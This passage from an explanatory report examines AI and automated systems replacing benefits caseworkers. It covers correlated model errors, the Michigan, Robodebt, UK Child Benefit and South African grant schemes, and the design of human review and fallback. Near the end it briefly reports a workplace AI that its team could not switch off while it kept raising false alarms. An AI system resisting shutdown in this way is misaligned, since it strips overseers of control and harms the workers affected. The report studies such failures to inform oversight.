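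Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of shared data by training models to predict several facts about the same people, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same people's records or each on a different sample. Sharing data generally increased the number of people for whom every model was wrong, but barely changed the models' error rates. The pattern was much stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups could miss it. Sharing a large general-purpose model had mixed effects. In the image tests, models built on a shared model had fewer joint failures than models trained from scratch.

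*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains how shared data can cause models to repeat the same error. If a rare group of qualified people is missing from the data, every model trained on it may reject them. Suppose the group makes up 1 in 10,000 claimants and three offices train their models on the same 10,000 claims. There is a 37% chance that all three models lack any example of the group. If each office has its own 10,000 claims, that chance falls to 5%. Sharing does damage when it replaces other sources of information, but it can help when it combines them. If the three offices pooled their 30,000 separate claims, the chance that all three models lack an example would still be 5%, and otherwise all three would have at least one.

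In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, twenty firms used AI models to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. With a variety of real models, about 20% had none. If every firm had used the same model, the figure would have been 75%, because all of them would have interviewed the same people. Some applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the 20% doesn't measure how many were unfairly rejected.

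Monoculture can also hurt the institutions, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than their own staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, one after the other. If both use the algorithm's ranking, the second firm gets the algorithm's runner-up. If the second firm ranks the candidates independently, it will often prefer someone else. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either is, under fairly general assumptions, a better hire on average than the runner-up. A slightly more accurate shared algorithm may not make up for the loss of independence. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in some cases each firm does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither had it.

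### Replies from the job market

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) is the fullest defence of monoculture. Raghavan also helped to introduce the concept. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, though a shared algorithm changes which ten. The firms can't all hire the top-ranked candidate, so most have to go further down the list.

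Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market in which each firm had a single vacancy. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because they had several offers to choose from. The firms did best with the latest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their correlated errors. The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan identified also appear to be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared algorithm could combine the information in many separate ones and do better than all of them, although this may be impractical.

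These are good replies for hiring, but public benefits work differently. A programme that wrongly refuses one family doesn't free a place for another, because everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to help. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture can exclude more people where nothing limits the number of winners, as with film awards, which could all go to the same actor. Most benefit and insurance schemes don't limit the number of successful claims either, so if several programmes use similar models, correlated errors can leave more people with no help at all.

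### The cost of inconsistent people

The workers' yearly total is steady because one worker's bad record offsets another's good one, but that doesn't help the claimant whose file goes to the wrong desk. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make the general point in their 2021 book *Noise*. By noise they mean unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. If an insurer charges one customer too much and another too little, the average price may be right, but the insurer has made two costly mistakes. The book uses a standard equation from statistics:

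Mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Removing noise improves accuracy even if the bias stays the same. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein see this as one of the main advantages of rules and algorithms.

In the benefits office, a claimant whose file goes to a worker with a 7% error rate is more than twice as likely to get a wrong decision as one whose file goes to a worker with a 3% rate, and nothing about the claimants justifies the difference. A single model comes closer to treating identical files identically, though perhaps not perfectly, since separate runs of one language model had an error correlation of 0.68, not 1. Differences between workers give a wrongly refused claimant some hope of a better result from someone else, but a system that relies on this favours people with the time and confidence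 to apply again.

Workers' errors are not independent of one another either. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents. Benefits workers who learned from the same faulty manual will make the same mistake. If claims decided by different workers have an error correlation of just 0.001, the standard deviation of the office's yearly errors rises from 230 to about 720. At 0.01, the yearly errors vary exactly as much with the 100 workers as with the single model.

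The available evidence suggests that people's errors on the same case are correlated, but less than AI models' errors. Kohli estimates that ten people's answers to the sentence questions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. This implies an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a wider gap in forecasting. Three older models' errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. The human figures come from other questions, and part of the 0.77 is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

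Some of the models' shared errors may come from people. Spiro found that the models overestimated and underestimated the same topics as human forecasters had before ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence because there were only five topics. According to *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), dermatologists' errors partly predict which cases AI models will get wrong. Replacing people with a model that learned from them can therefore keep the prejudices they share while removing the differences between them.

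### Correcting a shared error once

To stop workers from misreading the new payslip, the office has to reach all 100 of them, and some will forget. If a model misreads it, the office can correct the model once, and the correction applies to every later claim. Other offices that use the same model can benefit too. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when all the outcomes come from one algorithm. In the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, for example, changing what the algorithm predicted removed most of its bias. Retraining thousands of doctors would be unlikely to remove as much bias as quickly.

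When an AI system repeats an error, finding the cause lets people trace every affected case. This is a real advantage over human workers, but somebody has to find the error first. People might notice half of a set of scattered mistakes, but they tend to catch either all or none of the mistakes that share a cause. Suppose an error in handling payslips leads to 2,000 wrongful benefit denials a year. If the office finds it after a month, about 170 people have lost benefits, compared with 4,000 if it takes two years. The automated benefit systems of Michigan and Australia repeated wrong findings on a large scale before the authorities stopped them.

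To find such errors early, the office needs to continuously investigate a random sample of decisions, using evidence from outside the file. Checking only the claims on which two AI systems disagree would miss the errors they share. If investigators redo 100 random claims a month, the first month's sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of the payslip errors. For an error that affects 1 claim in 1,000, the chance is under 10% a month, and the average wait is about ten months. Finding one case of a shared error can lead investigators to the others, but only if they ask why the decision was wrong and which other claims have the same feature.

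The sample of decisions checked for errors must include refusals. Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that an algorithm that keeps passing over an option never produces evidence that the option was good. A benefits office has the same problem if it never investigates the people it turns away. If it then retrains the model on its own past decisions, the wrongful denials are treated as correct answers, and the model learns to repeat them.

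Once the office knows the cause, it has to find everyone affected. It needs the original documents, the model's reading of each one and a record of which version of the model made the decision. Xerox could not find everyone affected, partly because it had no list of customers to warn. A vendor that sells one model to 20 benefits offices should have such a list, and its contracts should require it to tell all 20 when one of them reports a fault.

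The office also needs someone with the authority to suspend the model, and enough staff to decide claims while it is suspended. It should test any correction on old claims before using it, because a bad correction affects as many claims as a good one. Finally, the office has to reopen the past cases itself and pay what it owes. Correcting the model helps only new claimants, and if the office waits for appeals, most of the people it has already wrongly refused may never learn that the decision was wrong.

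## More decisions at lower cost: automated fraud and debt findings in public benefits

The benefits office decides about 100,000 claims a year whoever does the work, because the number depends on how many people apply. But the office chooses how many fraud investigations to open, and the main limit is staff time. Suppose its investigators examine 20,000 cases a year and wrongly find fraud or debt in 5% of them, which harms 1,000 people. An automated system that is wrong just as often but costs very little per case would let the office examine 400,000 cases a year, and its wrong findings would harm 20,000 people.

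Accuracy may also fall as the number of cases grows. Investigators with limited time start with the most suspicious files, so the extra cases tend to have weaker evidence. If the system is wrong on 5% of the first 20,000 cases but 15% of the other 380,000, it makes 58,000 wrong findings. A pilot that used only the most suspicious files would not reveal the higher error rate.

Automation also speeds up the harm done before anyone intervenes:

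Wrong findings before the office stops = findings per week × share wrong × weeks until it stops

Investigators who make 400 findings a week, 5% of them wrong, make 200 wrong findings in ten weeks. A system with the same error rate that makes 8,000 findings a week makes 4,000 wrong ones in that time. More complaints might alert the office sooner, but the office would have to stop the system within half a week to keep the total at 200.

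Agencies often keep the cost per case low by shifting the burden of proof onto the claimant. An investigator who suspects undeclared earnings can phone the employer, whereas an automated process can send the claimant a letter and treat a missing reply as confirmation. Suppose it sends 10,000 letters, 2,000 of them to people who have done nothing wrong, and 30% of those people miss the letter or can't find the documents it asks for. The office then makes 600 wrong findings. A clearer letter would reduce that number without any change to the software, but the office may never learn of the errors because it records them as confirmed cases.

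These effects mattered in programmes in Michigan, Australia, the UK and South Africa. The programmes used fixed rules and record matching, not machine learning, and nobody appears to have shown that any of them was as accurate as staff. They are therefore evidence about volume, speed and the burden of proof, but not about what happens when a system is as accurate as the workers it replaces.

### Michigan's fraud findings

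Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide that claimants had committed fraud. The process began when information about a claim conflicted, such as when the claimant and an employer had reported different things. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) later described how the system sends a questionnaire to resolve the conflict and determine whether any misrepresentation was intentional. In the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that questionnaires went to online accounts they no longer used, and that MiDAS treated a missing reply as fraud.

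The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The penalty, the highest in the country, was four times the sum involved, so someone accused of obtaining $2,000 by fraud could owe another $8,000. Government Technology reports that the state took money from people's wages and seized their tax refunds to collect.

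MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this figure is for decisions made by the computer system. The 93% is the error rate among the reviewed fraud findings, not among all the system's decisions. A system that checks a million claims, makes 21,000 false findings of fraud and no other mistakes is 97.9% accurate, so a system can be very accurate overall even when most of its fraud findings are false.

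Claimants wrongly found to have committed fraud had not always received the right amount. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) attributes only 5% of the reversals to there having been no overpayment. Some of the other claimants had probably received too much through an honest mistake, and would still have had to repay the excess, but without the penalty. The agency owed a refund in 13% of the reversed cases, and in many others it had not yet collected any of the penalty.

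The agency then widened its review to people who had received a fraud penalty and never appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 cases and began refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). An agency that treated the lack of an appeal as evidence of accuracy would have counted all of these cases as correct. The reviews did not test whether staff would have done better on the same cases, although it is hard to believe that careful investigators would have been wrong 93% of the time.

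State officials should have known about a problem with the system's data more than a year before August 2015, according to records that Government Technology describes. At its average pace, MiDAS flagged about 28,000 cases a year. After August 2015, the agency kept the system but required a person to verify every finding of fraud. Claimants sued, and in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed them to seek damages from the state, which then settled.

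### Australia's averaged incomes

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid social security. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the government compared these reports with tax records. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains that the scheme divided a person's annual income by 26 to estimate their income in each fortnight. Where the estimate differed from what the person had reported, the scheme automatically raised a debt.

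Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she is earning nothing. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights, in work | Last 13 fortnights, on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
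| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$50 |

The scheme would calculate that she had received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owed A$5,850, when she owed nothing. Her yearly income in the tax records was correct, and so was the division by 26. A test of how accurately the software read and processed its data would have found no errors.

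Income averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. A researcher who gave expert evidence on robodebt writes in Austaxpolicy that very few benefit recipients with earnings had stable incomes over the year. The same researcher notes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students were especially likely to be misjudged because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

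Before Robodebt, the department reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the legal blog Barnold Law (2023). It chose the files with the largest discrepancies that were most likely to involve overpayment, and a compliance officer checked each one. By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notifications a week, LSJ reports. These counts are not strictly comparable because, as BTW Media points out, published figures on Robodebt sometimes mix letters that opened a review with notices of debt. But Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Even spread over five years, that is about 105,000 people a year, about five times the number of manual reviews.

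The scheme also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. It covered debts as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so a recipient might need payslips from several years earlier to show that an average was wrong. Debt collectors could pursue people who didn't respond, and the government could take their tax refunds.

Complaints limit the harm from a system only if someone acts on them. The Robodebt scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary from Australia's financial regulator, APRA, but the government continued to raise debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. One phase of the programme, which began in early 2017, included 681,292 reviews, according to a footnote in the Australian Government's response to the inquiry.

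The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded that averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the law's rules for calculating income. The commissioner called it a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. The case against Robodebt therefore rested on flaws in the method itself, not on a comparison with compliance officers' error rate.

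The government settled a class action in 2020 and agreed in 2025 to pay further compensation. It has also accepted the recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), some only in principle. One recommendation is that staff should not start or continue recovering a debt while a person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows this. This would reduce the harm from wrong findings, though it would not make findings more accurate.

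### British families and flight records

In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, stopped the Child Benefit of 23,794 claimants because travel data suggested they had left the country. By April 2026 it had restored or confirmed the benefit for 59% of them and judged 38% ineligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The rest were still waiting for a final answer.

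The Home Office, which controls the border, had matched Child Benefit records with data from airlines and passed on claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The airline data included people who had booked a flight but not taken it. One family never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The data also left out ferries, trains and the land border with Ireland, so some people who had flown out and come home another way appeared to still be abroad.

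HMRC knew the data had gaps, and it had dealt with some of them in a 2024 pilot. Experienced staff first checked payroll records and set aside 527 of 4,183 matches because the claimant was still working in the UK. HMRC then stopped payments to the other 3,656 and judged 61% of them ineligible, a better result than the 50% in its other Child Benefit investigations.

HMRC did not have the same experienced staff for the full rollout, so it used temporary staff and moved the payroll check to the end of the process. Its form for travellers to most European countries had 73 questions, compared with 14 in the pilot. The data covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. When it finally ran a simpler version of the payroll check, it restored 5,327 payments. Those families' payments would not have been suspended if HMRC had run that check first.

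The harm grew quickly. HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks and about 22,200 in the next seven. It realised around mid-October that it needed to act, but between 13 October and the time it stopped, it opened roughly 10,600 more enquiries, over 40% of the total.

This is the only one of the four programmes that allows even a rough comparison between more and less expert checking. The National Audit Office estimates that 54% of the matches HMRC investigated in the pilot were ineligible, compared with 38% in the rollout. HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone, so some of the 59% may not have been entitled. But HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, so the 38% may include some who were entitled. Neither percentage measures accuracy against a firm ground truth.

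HMRC says that it did not use automated decision-making and that its staff made each decision to suspend or end a payment. Even so, cheap data matching supplied far more cases than experienced staff could check. In its impact assessment, HMRC had predicted that the scheme would affect less than 1% of claimants, who would face a "small additional administrational burden". It was right about the percentage, since the 14,156 claimants whose benefit HMRC restored or confirmed are about 0.2% of the 6.9 million families who receive Child Benefit. But its description of the burden left out the effect of losing the money while looking for bank statements and a letter from the doctor. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

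### South Africa's automated means test

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to about 8 million people with little or no income. The social security agency compares applicants with government databases, such as tax and student aid records, and checks their bank accounts every month. If more than R624 comes in during the month, the agency refuses the grant. The bank check counts any money received as income, even if it is a loan or money the applicant is holding for a relative.

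In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared both checks unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. According to the judgment (Twala, 2025), both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. The government had argued that applicants should correct their own entries, which the judge called "absurd". Applicants who appealed had to show that the records were wrong, but they could not submit new evidence.

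The court did not measure the system's accuracy or compare it with that of officials. The organisations that brought the case cited a rough estimate from a 2021 report, based on the age of the unemployment data, that the checks wrongly rejected 35% of eligible applicants. The court did not adopt that estimate. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when new rules took effect. The same rules cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so automation can't account for the whole drop.

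Monthly checks make even a low error rate serious. If the system wrongly refused 1% of 8 million recipients, 80,000 people would go without the grant that month. Someone who faces a 1% risk every month has an 11% chance of at least one wrong refusal in a year, if errors are independent from month to month. If the cause is an outdated record, the same person may lose the grant every month until somebody corrects the record.

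The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that counsel for the agency acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal. He also argued that with about 15 million people on the system, replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". The court had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

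The argument about paralysis has some force, because the government set up the grant within months of the start of the pandemic and could hardly have interviewed every applicant. Even the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, who criticizes the scheme, says in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful. But the agency could keep its automated checks and still let people explain a deposit or submit a document when they appeal. In the High Court, the government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

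### What more checking recovers

Defenders of automated checking can fairly point out that staff never had time to find many of the errors. Before MiDAS, Michigan's auditor estimated that mistakes and fraud at the unemployment office had cost the state $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). In the UK, a parent can claim Child Benefit for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16. HMRC estimates that it overpaid £270 million in 2024–25 through fraud and error, and its older checks missed people who moved abroad without telling HMRC. HMRC also argued that asking every family to reconfirm eligibility would be a greater burden than investigating a few.

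Whether an extra finding is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to be wrong:

Gain from one more finding = (1 − w) × value of a correct finding − w × harm of a wrong finding − cost of the case

Here w is the share of the extra findings that are wrong. Suppose each correct finding saves the benefits office a $500 wrongful payment and each wrong one does $3,000 of harm. If w is 5% and an investigator costs $400 per finding, each extra finding loses $75 on average, so the office is right not to pursue it. With a system that costs $20 per case, each extra finding gains $305 on average. So if the system really is as accurate as investigators, the benefit of the extra findings outweighs the harm to the additional 19,000 people, and an office could reasonably go ahead, provided it also pays to find and compensate them.

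The gain disappears when w reaches about 14%. If 15% of the 380,000 extra findings are wrong, the extra findings lose an average of $45 each, or about $17 million a year. The office would then do better to use the system only on the 20,000 most suspicious files. It can find this out only by measuring the error rate among the extra cases separately, because the results for the first 20,000 would still look good.

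The British rollout may well have passed this test. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, less than half of what it had expected for the year. That is about £4,200 for each of the 14,156 claimants whose benefit HMRC restored or confirmed. Leaving aside running costs and the loss of public trust, the rollout did more good than harm if the average wrongful suspension did less than £4,200 of damage. The average was probably lower than that, because the benefit is £27.05 a week for a first child and HMRC had settled 93% of the eligible cases by the end of December, though some families will have suffered much more.

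But HMRC could have recovered much of the same money while harming far fewer people, as its new version of the scheme is meant to do. Since March 2026 it has checked payroll records first and given claimants at least a month to reply before it stops any payment. It began with only 50 new cases a week and then raised the number to 100. The National Audit Office says HMRC should not let the experience deter it from trying new ways to tackle fraud.

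HMRC estimated from the pilot's results that the scheme would return about £14 for every £1 spent. That figure counted the fraud and error the scheme would prevent and the cost of running it, but not the harm to eligible families. An agency that leaves out this harm will keep adding cases as long as each one brings in more than it costs to process, however many are wrong.

Automated fraud detection may also create more cases than people can settle. Michigan's unemployment agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. About 800,000 were still open at the end of that period, and the agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. Some of those claims were fraudulent, since the state's auditor estimated, according to Bridge Michigan, that $10.2 billion had gone to people who were ineligible or potentially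 ineligible during the pandemic. But honest claimants whose cases were open and unpaid also went without money, as people wrongly accused by MiDAS had.

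## Human review and the ability to return to human work

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually required a person to verify every fraud finding its software made. Many buyers of AI systems promise in advance that staff will catch the system's mistakes, decide the cases it can't handle, or resume the work if it fails. The AI's accuracy alone does not show how well this fallback works, or how many errors still reach claimants.

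### Approving every decision

In the simplest design, the AI drafts a decision, and a worker reads the draft alongside the claim and approves or corrects it before the office sends it out. Google produces much of its software this way. According to *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), AI generates about three-quarters of the company's new code and engineers approve it.

A reviewer can remove errors but can also add them:

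Final error rate = AI's error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses + AI's accuracy × share of correct drafts the reviewer spoils

Suppose the benefits office's AI drafts the wrong decision on 5% of claims. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and spoils 1% of the correct drafts lowers the final error rate to about 3%. A reviewer who catches 20% and spoils 2% raises it to 5.9%, so the office would make fewer mistakes with no reviewer. Spoiling even a small share of the correct drafts matters because there are 19 of them for every wrong one.

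In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested how the quality of AI advice affects the people who receive it. He hired 181 professional recruiters, who each read 44 job applications and chose which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications described real people, whose scores on an international skills test were used to check the recruiters' choices. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with AI advice of a stated quality. The results below cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

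| Advice | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Right about 75% of the time | About 75.5% | About 30 seconds |
| Right about 85% of the time | About 74.5% | About 19 seconds |
| Almost always right | About 85% | About 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker AI clearly took more time than those with the better one. But the one-point difference in their accuracy could easily be due to chance. On a second score, which also counted how confident recruiters were, the group with the weaker AI did better by a margin of borderline statistical significance. So the experiment is good evidence that better advice makes people work less carefully, but only weak evidence that it makes their decisions worse.

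Inattention can't explain everything in the table either. A recruiter who blindly followed the 85% AI would have been right about 85% of the time. The recruiters who used it followed its advice on only about 74% of applications and were about ten points less accurate than the AI alone. They relied on it enough to save time but still overrode a lot of good advice. A buyer who adds human approval to an AI that is right 85% of the time can't assume the final decisions will be at least as accurate.

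Wrong AI advice can do more damage than average accuracy suggests. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a test with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each rated their concern about ten patients on a scale from 0 to 10, sometimes without AI and sometimes with an AI's predicted chance of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, or both. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. The most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%, which presumably means participants worried more about stable patients than about those in danger.

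The notes hardly helped, even when they contradicted the prediction. This is a problem for offices that rely on an explanation beside each draft to alert the reviewer to errors. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and experienced staff might resist bad advice better. But *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of mammograms in which the effect also appears. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time, but only 19.8% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

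Better AI also makes careful inspection more expensive to motivate. Singh and colleagues summarise this argument by Bastani and Cachon, who call it the human-AI contracting paradox. A simple version shows how it can arise. Suppose inspecting a claim properly costs a worker $1 worth of effort and catches any error. The office can't observe the effort, so it pays a bonus for every claim that turns out to be right. A worker who skips the inspection still gets the bonus whenever the AI was right, so inspecting raises the chance of a bonus only by the AI's error rate:

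Smallest bonus that makes inspection worthwhile = cost of inspection / AI's error rate

The bonus must be at least $20 if the AI is wrong on 5% of claims. If the AI is wrong on 1%, the bonus must be at least $100, and the office pays it on nearly every claim. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI. The office could instead pay only for errors that reviewers find. This would cost about $1 per claim at either error rate, but it would tempt staff to report errors that aren't there. The office could also mix in claims with known errors, so that reviewers find mistakes often enough to keep looking and the office can measure how many they catch.

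### When a person and an AI do better together

The argument for human review is that people and AI systems make different mistakes. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies it to laboratory safety, where people miss hazards because they are tired or concentrating on something else, and an AI has other weaknesses. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards, an AI notices 70%, and their misses are independent, both miss only 20% × 30% = 6%. If the researcher is tired and notices only half, adding the AI cuts the share of missed hazards from 50% to 15%.

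These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the researcher acts on every correct warning and that one person's lapses are independent of the AI's. Correlation weakens this kind of check just as it does when one AI checks another. If the misses in the first example had a correlation of 0.5, the pair would miss 15% of hazards instead of 6%. Radpour accepts that the most dangerous errors are correlated ones, which arise when people defer uncritically to the AI.

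There is also evidence of gains from pairing people with AI. Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. Singh and colleagues report that a large review of experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI is the stronger one. Both findings can be true because a pair can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did with the 85%-accurate AI.

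Matched accuracy may therefore be a good starting point for combining human workers and AI, since there is no clear reason to defer to either. But they would find it harder to share the work of deciding a benefits claim than of looking for hazards in a laboratory. Either can raise the alarm about a hazard, and a false alarm does little harm, whereas somebody has to settle every disagreement about a claim.

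Singh and colleagues mention workplaces where people must commit to a judgement before they consult the AI. This keeps the AI's mistakes from influencing a worker's first decision, but it saves no labour on the claims handled this way. The benefits office could use this method mainly for claims that the AI would deny, without telling workers how it chose them. It would have to include some claims that the AI would pay, or workers would soon guess that the AI's answer was always a denial.

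### Passing uncertain cases to staff

An office saves more if the AI decides the claims it can handle and leaves the rest to workers. The office first sets a gate, a rule for which of the AI's decisions it will accept, such as a minimum confidence level. The AI then drafts a decision on each claim. If the draft passes the gate, the office issues it without human review; otherwise, a worker decides the claim. Similarly, Waymo's driverless cars complete rides on their own but call a remote specialist for guidance when the road ahead is ambiguous.

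Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, works out when such a process is more accurate than staff alone. In slightly simplified form, the result is:

Gain in accuracy = share of cases the AI decides × (workers' error rate on those cases − AI's error rate on those cases)

The formula leaves out the cases that go to staff because Tan assumes that staff decide them as well as they would have if the office had never bought the AI, so the errors on those cases are the same with or without it. The formula therefore compares the AI with workers on the accepted cases only. Workers' overall error rate is the wrong figure to use, because it includes hard cases that the AI never decides.

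Suppose 80,000 of the benefits office's 100,000 claims are easy. Workers are wrong on 1% of the easy claims and 21% of the hard ones, which gives their usual 5% overall. The AI decides only the easy claims and is wrong on 3% of them:

| | Errors on 80,000 easy claims | Errors on 20,000 hard claims | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers decide everything | 800 | 4,200 | 5,000 |
| AI decides easy claims, workers decide hard ones | 2,400 | 4,200 | 6,600 |

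The AI makes three times as many mistakes as workers would on the same claims, so the office has 1,600 more errors a year. A vendor could still truthfully say that the AI is wrong on 3% of its claims and the workers on 5% of theirs.

The office can compare the system with its workers by running the gate on a sample of past claims that investigators have rechecked, then counting each one's errors on the claims the gate accepts. Workers would be wrong on only about four easy claims in a sample of 500, so the office needs a much larger sample. Once the system is in use, workers no longer see the easy claims, so the office must send them a random sample of those claims to keep the human baseline up to date.

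Tan's assumption about the remaining cases could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If the office kept all its staff, they would have far more time for each hard claim. If that cut their error rate on those claims from 21% to below 13%, the improvement would more than make up for the AI's extra mistakes. But staff might do worse if the AI's rejected draft influences them. Tan suggests hiding the draft or having staff reach their own view before seeing it.

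Sometimes a gate can use ordinary software to check the AI's output against a written rule, rather than depend on the AI's confidence. The AI's own reliability then matters much less. In Tan's case study, an AI wrote a program that defined the shape of part of an aircraft wing, and the program had to pass 23 automatic checks before engineers could use it. It passed them all at the first attempt. Later, some calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation had settled on a stable answer, so the process referred those results to an engineer instead of passing them.

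If the checking software is sound and the written rule captures everything that matters, the gated process is at least as accurate as staff alone, however often the AI's drafts fail the check. The second condition is harder to meet. Software can confirm that a claimant's income is below the limit, but it will approve a wrong denial if whoever wrote the rule forgot an exception in the law. Tan counts such mistakes in the AI's error rate on accepted cases and points out that approving a written rule does not prove it is complete.

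### Giving the work back

The most demanding fallback is to suspend a failing AI and send every incoming claim to staff, who need the time and knowledge to decide them.

Even switching a system off can be difficult. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that sent technicians out on jobs and raised false alarms. Engineers said the team responsible for it was "unable to turn off the bot", even in situations that only a human operator could understand.

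That incident is one of many in the study, whose abstract counts 1,524 reports. The main analysis covers 214 workplace incidents from a public database. The researchers first surveyed 202 workers about the traits they preferred in AI, such as precise rather than basic. A language model then read the news coverage of each incident and judged whether the AI had shown a trait that workers did not want for that task, and whether the incident would have happened without that trait. By this measure, unwanted traits contributed to 179 of the incidents, or 84%.

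That figure is less striking than it sounds. The most common mismatch was an AI that gave basic answers when workers wanted precise ones, and almost any factual mistake could fit that description. The study also attributes about three-quarters of the mismatched tasks to developers' design choices, but it inferred those choices from a survey of 197 developers rather than from the people who built the systems involved. News reports can't provide an error rate, so the study doesn't show whether human workers would have had fewer incidents.

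In its human resources cases, the typical complaint was that systems made quick, final decisions when workers wanted decisions they could understand and challenge. For instance, Amazon's system for managing delivery drivers dismissed people largely on punctuality data, with little human involvement. The researchers found no incident caused by an AI that was too easy to understand or too open to challenge. Delays from a slow but explainable system may not make the news, but the pattern suggests that an office planning a fallback gives up little safety by insisting on a way to override the AI.

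Staff numbers are a harder constraint. If an office can't decide claims as fast as they arrive, the backlog is:

Backlog = weeks without the system × (claims arriving per week − claims staff can decide per week)

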